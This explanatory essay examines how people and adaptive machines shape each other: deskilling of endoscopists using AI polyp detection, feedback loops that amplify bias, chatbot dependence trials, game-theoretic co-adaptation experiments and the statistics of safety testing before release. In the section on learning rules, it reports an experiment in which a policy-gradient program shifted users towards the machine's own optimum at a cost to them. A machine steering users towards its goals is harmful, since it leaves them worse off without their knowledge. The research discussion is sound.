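People may also fail to learn a skill in the first place. Scientific American describes a randomised trial in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted engineers did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, a skill needed to supervise an AI assistant. The quiz tested what they had learned from one task, so it shows weaker learning rather than the loss of an established skill.

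### What happened to the endoscopists

The best-known evidence that AI can erode an expert's skill comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous type of polyp. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate in examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the centres introduced a program that marks polyps.

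The centres were in a randomised trial that switched the program on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could study unaided work by doctors who regularly used AI. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the program arrived, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

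Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after.

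The study cannot show that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never received the program. At about the same time, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload could itself have lowered detection through fatigue or lack of time.

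The fall was also uneven across centres and endoscopists. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, dropped by 12.1 points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that large drops at the better centres could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate fell by 15.1 points among the five female endoscopists and by 2.9 points among the 14 men, but with groups this small, a few individuals could account for much of the difference.

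With the program switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This was also lower than their unaided rate before the program arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the doctors had only become careless on days without AI, their rate with AI should not have fallen. A lower rate both with and without AI could mean that they had lost skill and the program only partly made up for it, or that the patients or working conditions had changed.

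Three months is a short time for someone with decades of experience to forget how to find a polyp, so it seems more plausible that the doctors changed how they searched. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Both results are consistent with people searching less thoroughly when they feel protected.

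Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title, proposed a more favourable reading, "skill reallocation". A doctor who relies on a program to spot polyps may spend less effort on scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to remove. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the program is absent or wrong. The Polish study could not fully test this idea, partly because it had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for better trials.

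### Attempts to find the same effect

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

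This weakens the case for permanent harm but doesn't rule out a fall as large as some compatible with the Polish data. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors' odds ratio between the first and last phases runs from 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end would correspond to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The measure also ignores smaller polyps, which an inattentive doctor might be most likely to miss.

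The two studies also measured unaided work under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after AI is removed. Even if so, the Polish result would matter to a hospital whose AI program is sometimes unavailable, because its doctors would never have a long break from AI in which to recover.

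A longer Japanese study also found no decline over time in detection without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. It analysed 4,712 examinations by 53 endoscopists, after matching patients on recorded characteristics. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, though three years of ordinary experience may have improved them anyway. The study also did not randomise patients. Examinations without AI found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients, compared with 0.7% in the AI group. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team attributes this difference mainly to unmeasured differences between the groups, which would also make comparisons of their detection rates less reliable.

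The studies suggest that doctors can get worse at unaided detection within months, but they don't establish how large the loss usually is or even that it usually occurs. They also cover very few doctors. In Norway, three of the experienced endoscopists got worse between the first and last phases and three got better, so some could have a real loss even if the average change is near zero. A hospital would need to test its own staff with the program off to know whether their detection had got worse.

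### When the machine's errors become the person's

A machine can also change what people believe they see. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this with 1,401 participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In one experiment, people looked at groups of 12 faces and judged whether they were, on average, more sad or more happy. People leaned slightly towards sadness, choosing it about 53% of the time. A program trained on these answers chose sadness about 65% of the time.

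New participants who saw the program's answers became more likely to judge faces as sad. Interacting with other people had a smaller effect, partly because the program had exaggerated the original bias and partly because people treated its answers differently from other people's. Participants often underestimated how much the program had influenced them. In other experiments, an accurate program improved people's judgements, so whether their judgements got better or worse depended on the quality of the program.

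These experiments were short and used simple tasks, so they show that the mechanism exists but not how strong it would be after a year in a hospital. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical longer loop in radiology, in which doctors get used to confirming a program's suggestions, the program learns from the confirmations, and both gradually become worse at noticing what the program misses. The paper uses this example to support a wider argument that people adapt to AI once it is deployed, which invalidates the tests done beforehand.

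Whether such a loop amplifies errors probably depends on whether the person can independently check the result. Casey Harrell's speech decoder also learns from sentences he confirms, but he knows what he meant to say. A radiologist looking at a faint shadow doesn't already know the answer, and may never receive a biopsy result for a patient whom both the radiologist and the program judged healthy. Rising agreement between the two would then look like success even if they were making more of the same mistakes.

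### Several weeks with a chatbot

Chatbots are less tightly coupled to their users than implants are, but researchers can randomise how hundreds of people use them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 participants to text or one of two voice styles, and to different kinds of conversation. Voice initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

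People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, and lonely people may choose to talk to a chatbot for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could compare types of use but could not tell whether using a chatbot was harmful overall.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included such a comparison in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days, and found no significant difference in social health or relationships. This is evidence against a large, rapid effect at a modest dose, but it cannot rule out harm to heavy users or over several years. Neither trial tested whether people became worse at a task they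 had handed over to the chatbot, so the two trials are better evidence about dependence than about lost skill.

### When practice with a machine helps

Working with a machine can also make people better. The seven less experienced doctors in Norway found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI, 39.5% while they had it and 36.3% after they lost it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate in the last phase was not clearly higher than in the first. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial had little chance of detecting a modest gain. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance by doctors who had trained with AI, but it is a retrospective study of only six endoscopists.

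Nor is every lost skill worth preserving. Few people need to do long division by hand now that they have calculators. For a polyp marker, the balance depends on how often doctors have to work without it. Suppose AI raises detection by b percentage points when it is on, doctors lose ℓ points when it is off, and it is off in a share q of examinations. The average change in detection is then

(1 − q)b − qℓ.

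Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which the rate was 8.1 points higher with AI. If ℓ is the Polish figure of 6.0, the average improves as long as AI is off in fewer than about 57% of examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors in such trials may have become worse at unaided work, which would exaggerate the benefit. If their unaided rate had already fallen by 6.0 points, the true gain would be only 2.1 points, and the threshold would drop to 26%.

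In a survey of 124 endoscopists reported in the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, about three-quarters said they used AI in more than 80% of screening and surveillance examinations. At that level of use, the average would improve under either assumption, but doctors would get less unaided practice than the Polish doctors did, so ℓ might grow. Detection is also an incomplete measure of benefit. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, puts the increase in removals of polyps that would not have become cancer at roughly 11–39%.

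Lost skill also matters more when the person has to act quickly. Bainbridge distinguished processes that an automatic system can shut down cheaply from those, such as an aircraft in flight, that someone or something must keep stable. An endoscopist whose program fails can slow down, look again or ask a colleague. The driver of a Level 2 car may have only a few seconds, so relying on the driver as the fallback requires evidence that the driver can still take over in that time after months of rarely having to.

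## Predicting where a learning person and a learning machine will settle

People usually get better at correcting a machine's errors with practice, and an adaptive machine also adjusts itself to correct them. Either kind of learning can work well alone, but the two can fail together because each learner corrects the whole error without allowing for the other's correction. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor have the same problem when they both step to one side and then both step back to the other.

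### Two learners and one error

Suppose someone controls a cursor with muscle signals, and it lands 10 cm to the left of its target. Before the next attempt, the person changes their aim enough to remove a fraction a of the error, and the machine changes its decoder enough to remove a fraction b. If eₙ is the error in round n, the next error is

eₙ₊₁ = (1 − a − b)eₙ.

The error shrinks to zero only if the factor 1 − a − b is between −1 and 1, so a + b must be between 0 and 2. If the factor is negative, the cursor lands on alternate sides of the target.

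| Who is learning | Factor | Size of a 10 cm error after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone (b = 1.2) | −0.2 | Under 0.01 cm |
| New user alone (a = 0.6) | 0.4 | Under 0.01 cm |
| New user and machine | −0.8 | 1.1 cm |
| Practised user alone (a = 1.0) | 0 | 0 cm |
| Practised user and machine | −1.2 | 62 cm |

This machine overcorrects by a fifth, but it settles within a few rounds alone and more slowly with a new user. Practice then raises the user's a from 0.6 to 1.0. With a fixed machine, the user would now remove the whole error in one round, but with this machine the error grows by a fifth each round. The system would therefore pass a test in the first month and fail later because the user had become more skilled, even though no part had broken.

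The pair becomes unstable when a passes 0.8. Accuracy at the end of a long session gives little warning of this, because below that point the error still dies away given enough time. Recovery time is a better warning, since an error takes about three rounds to halve at a = 0.6 and about 14 at a = 0.75.

Testing the machine alone would also lead to choosing the wrong design. After one round, a machine with b = 1.2 leaves 20% of the error, while a slower one with b = 0.4 leaves 60%. But when each works with the practised user, the faster machine leaves 120% and the slower one leaves 40%.

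Real systems are less simple than the equation, which treats a as fixed from round to round. The edge of the screen limits how far a cursor can go. A person may start correcting less after seeing the cursor swing from side to side, or after coming to rely on the machine, so the value of a can fall with use as well as rise. In practice, it is hard to know how it will change.

### When the two have different aims

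In the cursor example, the person and the machine reduce the same error. A real user also wants to avoid effort, and a designer may want the decoder to avoid extreme settings. With these added goals, it matters where the pair settles as well as whether it does.

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on more than one decision-maker. Each decision-maker has a cost function, a quantity it acts to minimize. A program's designers choose its cost function, and the program adjusts its output to lower that cost.

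A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions at which neither side could do better by changing only its own action. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side, the leader, knows how the follower will respond to each possible action and chooses accordingly. For example, a driver who has learned that a lane-keeping system resists every turn of the wheel can turn a little further from the start.

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested whether people reach the outcomes that this theory predicts. They recruited participants online and asked them to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible by moving a mouse or a finger. The position of the mouse or finger set the person's action, h. A program set the machine's action, m, which the participants could not see. The height of the bar depended on the person's cost,

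c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125,

while the program worked to lower a different cost,

c_M = ½m² + h² − hm.

For any fixed m, the person's cost is lowest at h = m/3 − 2/15. For any fixed h, the machine's cost is lowest at m = h. Both conditions hold only at h = m = −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium. If the machine instead copies the person at once, so that m always equals h, the person's cost becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person leading.

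Chasnov and colleagues chose the functions so that the possible outcomes would be far enough apart to distinguish. The costs in the table come from putting each pair of actions into the two functions.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
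| Each side has a correct model of the other | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

### How the machine's learning rule changed the outcome

Each of three groups of 20 people played against a different kind of program, in sessions of about 10 to 14 minutes. Everyone saw the same display and received the same instructions.

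The program in the first experiment used gradient descent, which means that it repeatedly moved its action a small way in the direction that lowered its cost. Its rule was

m_new = m − α(m − h),

where α sets the speed. Each person played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven speeds. At the slowest setting, the typical result was close to the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest, it was close to the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person leading, which is better for the person.

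The result at the slow end is weaker evidence than it may seem, because at α = 0 the program held m at −0.2, its value in the Nash equilibrium, and people only had to find the best response to a machine that never moved. The result at the fast end is more interesting because, if people had also used gradient descent, changing the machine's speed could not have moved the point where the pair came to rest. Instead, people took advantage of how the machine responded to them. A machine's learning rate can therefore affect where a pair settles as well as whether it settles.

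In the second experiment, the program estimated how people responded to it. Trials came in pairs, and in one of each pair the program added a small constant to its action. It then divided the change in the person's action by the change in its own to get s, an estimate of the person's response. From then on, the program changed its action by (1 − 2s)/(1 − s) for every unit change in the person's, which is the best rule for the program if s is correct.

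People responded to the new rule, the machine estimated their response again, and the cycle ran ten times. Behaviour moved towards the point at which each side has a correct model of the other, called a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. The change was statistically significant for the machine's rule but not for the actions. It helped the person, but the machine's better information about the person led to a worse result by the machine's own measure.

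The program in the third experiment had no model of the person. It set its action to a multiple of the person's, m = Lh, and tried two slightly different values of L in consecutive trials. It compared its own cost in the two trials, moved L in the direction that had lowered the cost, and then repeated this. The method is called policy gradient because the program adjusts its whole rule for responding (its policy) instead of a single action.

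Over ten rounds, this rule moved people from the human-led outcome to the machine's optimum. When m = Lh, the person's cost contains the term (2/15 − 22L/75)h, which is zero at L = 5/11. The person's cost is then lowest at h = 0, where the machine's cost is also lowest. The program had changed the choices available to people, who still made the best one they could.

By the costs in the table, this raised the person's cost by a fifth, from 0.080 to 0.096. The person was still better off than at the Nash equilibrium, so whether the program harmed them depends on which outcome is used for comparison. More important for safety, such a program can steer a user without its designers intending it to, as long as its cost differs from the user's and it has some freedom to vary how it responds.

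Behaviour matched the theory well but not exactly. At the end of the third experiment, the machine's cost did not differ significantly from its minimum, but the values of L still differed from the prediction. A test on 20 people can miss a moderate difference, so finding no significant difference from a predicted value gives only limited support for the prediction. Chasnov and colleagues also ran versions with different starting points and kinds of cost function.

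A related method can serve the user instead. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) tested a program that had no information about what the person was trying to minimise and could observe only the actions. The program held its action constant in one trial and linked it to the person's action in the next. The link let people pull the program part of the way towards the outcome they wanted, and the program used the result as its next starting point. In the simplest version, the theory predicts that the program's remaining error halves each round once it has located the person's best action. In experiments with 140 people, the program reliably approached the best outcome for the person.

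This is encouraging for devices such as powered exoskeletons, whose makers often cannot measure what the wearer cares about. But the trials lasted only 10 to 25 seconds, and the researchers told people what to minimise. Isa and colleagues name this as a key limitation. A person using an implant at home has no on-screen bar combining accuracy, tiredness and embarrassment into one number, and may weigh them differently next year.

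### Muscle signals and an adaptive decoder

In *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues applied game theory to a task closer to the use of an implant. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 under a different title. Madduri's doctoral thesis, *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (2024), gives the model in detail.

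In the simplest version of the model, the target is at 1. The user turns it into muscle activity of size E, and the decoder multiplies that activity by D, so the cursor lands at DE. Each side then lowers its own cost by gradient descent:

user's cost = (1 − DE)² + λE²

decoder's cost = (1 − DE)² + λD².

The first term is the error, and the second is a penalty on effort, weighted by λ. For the decoder, "effort" means the size of its settings.

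Without a penalty, the model contains the factor 1 − 2α_E − 2α_D, where α_E and α_D are the learning rates of the user and the decoder. This is the factor from the cursor example with a = 2α_E and b = 2α_D. A second factor is exactly 1, so nothing determines how much the user and the decoder each contribute. Strong muscle activity with a weak decoder gives the same cursor position as weak activity with a strong decoder, and the pair can drift between these combinations.

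With λ = 0.5, the factors become 1 − 2α_E and 1 − 2α_D, so the limit on each learner's rate does not depend on the other's rate. The limits are completely independent only at this value of λ. If both learners have the same rate, it must stay below 0.5 when there is almost no penalty, below 0.67 when λ = 0.25, and below 1 when λ = 0.5.

The penalty that widens the margin also makes the cursor settle at 1 − λ, short of the target. The cursor stops three quarters of the way to the target with λ = 0.25 and halfway with λ = 0.5. If λ exceeds 1, the only resting point is one where both sides do nothing. A designer who uses the penalty to stabilise a decoder therefore also has to check its effect on accuracy.

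To test the model, the researchers asked 14 people to follow a moving target with a cursor they controlled by tensing their forearm muscles. The device had 64 electrodes and updated its decoder every 20 seconds, according to Orange's *Co-adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans*. Each person did 16 five-minute trials. The researchers could not measure a user's learning rate in advance, so they compared a slow decoder with a fast one, and a low penalty with a high one.

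With the fast decoder, people followed the target less accurately and improved less during each trial. How they turned what they saw into muscle activity also changed less, by the study's estimate. Madduri suggests that the decoder changed too quickly for people to keep up. Changing the penalty affected people's effort but did not significantly change their accuracy.

These results agree with the model, but mostly qualitatively. The model predicted that too fast a decoder would disrupt learning and that a penalty on the decoder would affect the user's effort. Without the user's learning rate, it could not predict which decoder speed would be too fast for a given person. Amy Orsborn, a senior researcher on the study, says in Gillam (2026), *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, that engineers previously had no principled way to design such interfaces. The model gives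 them a reason to test learning rates and penalties first, but it does not forecast how a particular user will behave.

### What the experiment measured

Philip Waggoner has since challenged part of the study's interpretation in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (2026). He accepts that changing the decoder changed how the person and decoder behaved together, but argues that the data cannot, in general, establish how the person was learning.

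The researchers could not directly observe a user's way of responding, so they estimated it from stretches of data in which the decoder stayed fixed. For each stretch, they found the straight-line relationship that best linked what the user saw, x, to the muscle activity, u. They treated a change in this relationship from one stretch to the next as a sign that the user had adapted.

Waggoner's proof compares two imaginary users, one who always responds with u = Ex and one who responds with u = (E + Δ)x, where Δ keeps changing but its effects cancel out within each stretch of data. Suppose the second user responds with a strength of 1.5 for ten seconds and 0.5 for the next ten, and what they see varies by the same amount in both halves. The best straight-line fit over the whole 20 seconds has a strength of 1, the same as for a user who always responds with a strength of 1. The estimates therefore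 can't be used to tell the two users apart.

In this example, a careful analyst could still tell the users apart, because the line would fit the second user's data badly. Examining shorter stretches of the data would also reveal the change. The problem is harder when two things the user sees always vary together, such as the target's position and speed. No analysis of those data can then separate a response to position from a response to speed.

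The proof concerns learning that the estimates miss. Madduri and colleagues reported changes in the estimates, so the greater worry for their study is that the estimates could change without the user learning. Waggoner also raises this possibility, but less formally. A new decoder changes where the cursor goes and therefore what the user sees. If the user's true response is curved, the best straight line through it depends on which part of the curve the data cover. A user who reacts strongly to small errors and proportionately less to large ones would appear to have changed whenever a poor decoder made large errors more common.

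One piece of evidence for learning does not depend on these estimates. The second half of each session repeated the decoder conditions of the first half, and people followed the target more accurately the second time. The decoder started over in each trial, so the improvement probably came from the people. They could have found a better strategy for using their muscles or just become more familiar with the task. The improvement does not show what rule they followed in learning.

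A long-term forecast depends on that rule. In the cursor example, anyone who records the errors can work out a + b, then find a because the machine's b is known. This works only because the example assumes how the person learns. With a real user, several learning rules might fit this month's data equally well but give different predictions for the next version of the decoder.

Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder, so that some of what the user sees varies independently of the user's own behaviour. He also suggests longer experiments with fewer restarts, which could separate brief adjustments from lasting ones. Researchers could also model the user's hidden state, such as a growing skill, but this identifies the learning rule only if they can justify limits on how that state changes.

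### A fixed decoder as an alternative

A designer could avoid the problem of two learners by letting only the person learn. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) showed in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that, under certain assumptions, this need not reduce performance.

In their argument, every way of producing brain signals, combined with every decoder, gives some average error, and at least one combination gives the smallest possible error. Co-adaptation searches for that combination by changing the user's signals and the decoder in turn. If engineers can calculate the best combination beforehand, they can give the user its decoder from the start. A motivated user who can learn the matching signals will then reach the smallest possible error, and no adaptive decoder can do better.

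The logic is sound, so the main question is whether the assumptions hold. Engineers must know what the user is trying to achieve and which patterns of brain activity the user can learn to produce. In their detailed calculation, Merel and colleagues assumed that the user wants to minimise the average squared error and that the signals are linearly related to the intended movement, with known noise. They tested the method on people using a simulated implant and reported that the users could learn to match the calculated decoder and benefited as expected.

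The calculation also assumes that the relation between signals and noise stays the same. This is doubtful for an implant, because its electrodes and the surrounding tissue change over the years, and a decoder that was ideal in the first year could be a poor match four years later. Adaptation might also help a user reach a good combination even if it does not improve the final result. Madduri cites a study in which gradual changes to the decoder helped users control an interface that was hard to learn at first.

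Merel and colleagues point out that an adaptive decoder has similar problems if engineers do not know the user's aims or limits. A fixed decoder is still easier to test, because practice is much less likely to make the system unstable. In the cursor example, setting b = 0 makes the factor 1 − a, so the error dies away for any a between 0 and 2. A compromise is to keep the decoder fixed most of the time and replace it only when its performance falls. Each replacement would still disturb what the user had learned, but the tester would know when to look for problems.

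### From minutes to years

The experiments behind these models were short. Participants in Chasnov and colleagues' study played for less than 15 minutes, and those in the muscle-signal study did 80 minutes of trials. None of the studies predicted how a person and machine would behave together months or years later and then tested the prediction.

Longer studies of learning suggest why it would be risky to extend the models. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn, 2023) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately altered a decoder after people or animals had learned to use it. Users adapted within tens to hundreds of trials when they could compensate by aiming differently, but took several days when they had to produce new patterns of brain activity. The brain seems to use more than one kind of learning, and the balance depends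 on the task and on which brain area the device records from. Madduri's model gives the user one constant learning rate and leaves out faster and slower processes.

People can also change what they are trying to achieve. Casey Harrell switched to silent speech, which was less tiring but slightly less accurate. His choice fits a cost function that includes effort, but a model could have predicted it only if someone had known beforehand how much accuracy he would give up to save effort.

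Newer theory has not yet filled this gap. *A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes a theorem on when learning in a closed loop converges. Its worked case is theoretical, and Fu, Yan and colleagues say the hypotheses behind the framework still need experimental tests. Such a theorem can give the conditions under which a person and a machine will settle, but someone still has to show that a particular user will meet them for ten years.

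The cursor example shows how hard that could be even with very good data. Suppose a tester measures *a* every month for a year and sees it rise from 0.60 to 0.72. If it keeps rising by 0.01 a month, the pair becomes unstable after month 20. But the rise could be slowing towards a ceiling of 0.78, and the pair would then always settle. A smooth curve with that ceiling stays within 0.02 of the straight line during the first year, and most measurements of a person's behaviour would be too noisy to distinguish the two.

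A designer can make the system safer without knowing which curve is right. Reducing b from 1.2 to 0.4 would keep the pair stable for any a below 1.6. Errors would die away more slowly than at 1.2 only if the user corrected less than a fifth of each error (a below 0.2), for example after coming to rely on the machine.

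## Calculating how much safety testing before release can establish

Models cannot yet predict how a person and a machine will behave together in their tenth year of use, but testers can still let people use the system and count the harms. Testers can calculate how much use they need to observe with simple arithmetic. For rare harms, it is usually far more than a trial before release can provide.

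### How long a trial must run without a harm

Suppose that serious harms occur at a constant rate of p per user-year, and that one harm does not change the chance of another. The chance of getting through n user-years with no harm is then e^(−pn). To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, a tester needs a trial so long that a system with rate p would get through it without a harm only 5% of the time. Solving e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives

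n = (ln 20)/p ≈ 3/p.

For 99% confidence, the multiple rises from 3 to 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the same multiples for engineers who assess safety software.

Showing that a system meets a limit of one serious harm per 1,000 user-years, like the one suggested for the implant, therefore requires about 3,000 user-years with no serious harm. A trial with 30 volunteers would take 100 years to reach that total. If one serious harm occurs, the trial needs about 4,740 user-years, and if two occur, it needs about 6,300.

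Even a safe system can easily fail such a trial. If an implant's true rate of harm is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 user-years without a harm. If the rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. A maker who plans for exactly 3,000 user-years therefore needs a system much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing.

The 95% describes how hard the test would be for an unsafe system to pass, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. That chance also depends on what the assessor knew beforehand.

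The rule also works in reverse: after t user-years without a serious harm, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is 3/t. The touch-stimulation study had no serious stimulation-related events in 27 implant-years, so its upper bound is about 11% a year. Even that overstates what the study shows, because all 27 years came from five people. If only some people are prone to a harm, the relevant sample size is five, and the 95% upper bound on the share of future users who are prone to it is 45%.

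### When the years are not interchangeable

The 3/p rule treats every user-year as equivalent. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, this works for software only if the failure rate stays constant, future use has a mix of inputs identical to that of past use, and the records include every failure. They insist on "identical" because a rare input can matter greatly. In one assessment they describe, the developer was sure that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but the program soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

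If investigators notice only half of all serious harms, they need 6,000 user-years without a recorded harm to support the same limit. Gradual harms are easy to miss. For example, a doctor's loss of unaided skill will not appear in the records unless someone tests the doctor with the program off.

The mathematics also assumes that the system has no memory of earlier use. Ladkin and Littlewood note that some software nearly meets this assumption, such as a nuclear protection program that returns to the same starting state after each use. But drivers and implant users keep the habits they form, and an adaptive decoder keeps its training.

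A large but short trial can miss harm that takes years to appear. Suppose an implant causes no serious harm for four years and then harms 1% of its users each year. A maker could follow 3,000 people for one year, see no harm in those 3,000 user-years and conclude that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 per year. The true rate from year five would be ten times that limit. If the maker instead followed 300 people for ten years, it would collect the same number of user-years but should expect to see about 17 people harmed.

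To support a limit of 1 in 1,000 for each of the ten years separately, a trial would need about 3,000 harm-free user-years in each year. That means following about 3,000 people for a decade, or 30,000 user-years in total, before allowing for dropouts. Testers could combine the years only if they had good evidence that the risk does not rise over time.

### The argument about extremely rare failures

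Engineers have known since at least the early 1990s that very low failure rates are hard to establish by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the kind of target designers set for aircraft controls. Such a system would fail about once in 10 billion hours.

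| Units running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These are the shortest possible tests, and a test that stops at one failure has a high risk of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one. Butler and Finelli add that cost rarely allows more than ten units on test.

For someone who wears the implant all day, its limit of one harm per 1,000 user-years is about 1.1 harms per 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli call failure rates below 1 per 10 million hours "ultrareliability", and the implant's limit is just above that threshold.

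Butler and Finelli's table assumes a constant failure rate. They explain in a footnote that a changing rate requires even more testing. Testers would have to put the system into a random state appropriate to each time of interest and then test it there. Engineers can do this with a computer by loading its memory with the values it might hold seven hours into a flight, but they can't give a new driver the habits of someone who has supervised a Level 2 car for five years.

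Another approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. For one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Zhao and colleagues also object that, for systems that learn, a general trend of improvement does not mean that every update is an improvement, and the latest update matters most for safety.

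Littlewood and Strigini published a parallel argument in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor expresses what they know about an unknown rate as a probability distribution and updates it as results arrive. The distribution before testing is the prior, and the updated one is the posterior. Suppose the assessor starts with no information and treats all rates as equally plausible. After t user-years without a harm, the chance of another s user-years without one is

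t/(t + s).

A system that has run for 3,000 user-years without a harm thus has only a 50% chance of running for another 3,000 without one. To be 95% sure that 1,000 new users would all go unharmed for their first year, the assessor would first need to observe 19,000 user-years without a harm.

### Starting from what is already known

Assessors usually know something about the system before the trial. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use this knowledge without inventing a complete prior distribution, most of which they could not justify. When the data contain few or no failures, the invented details could easily determine the answer. Zhao and colleagues require only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the system meets its engineering goal". They then find the prior that is consistent with this statement and gives the least favourable result.

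Let p be the limit the assessor wants to establish, ε the stricter goal the engineers worked to, and θ the assessor's confidence before the trial that the system meets that goal. When a trial has no failures, the least favourable prior has just two possibilities. With probability θ, the system only just meets its goal and has a rate of ε. Otherwise its rate is a hair above p, which makes an unsafe system as hard as possible to detect. After n harm-free user-years, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

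θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives, when both rates are small,

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Suppose the implant has a limit of 1 in 1,000 and an engineering goal of 1 in 10,000. With 90% prior confidence, the numerator is ln(19/9), or 0.747, and the denominator is 0.0009, so the trial needs about 830 user-years instead of 3,000.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Harm-free user-years needed | Length with 30 volunteers |
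|---|---|---|
| 94% | 210 | 7 years |
| 90% | 830 | 28 years |
| 80% | 1,730 | 58 years |
| 50% | 3,270 | 109 years |
| 10% | 5,710 | 190 years |

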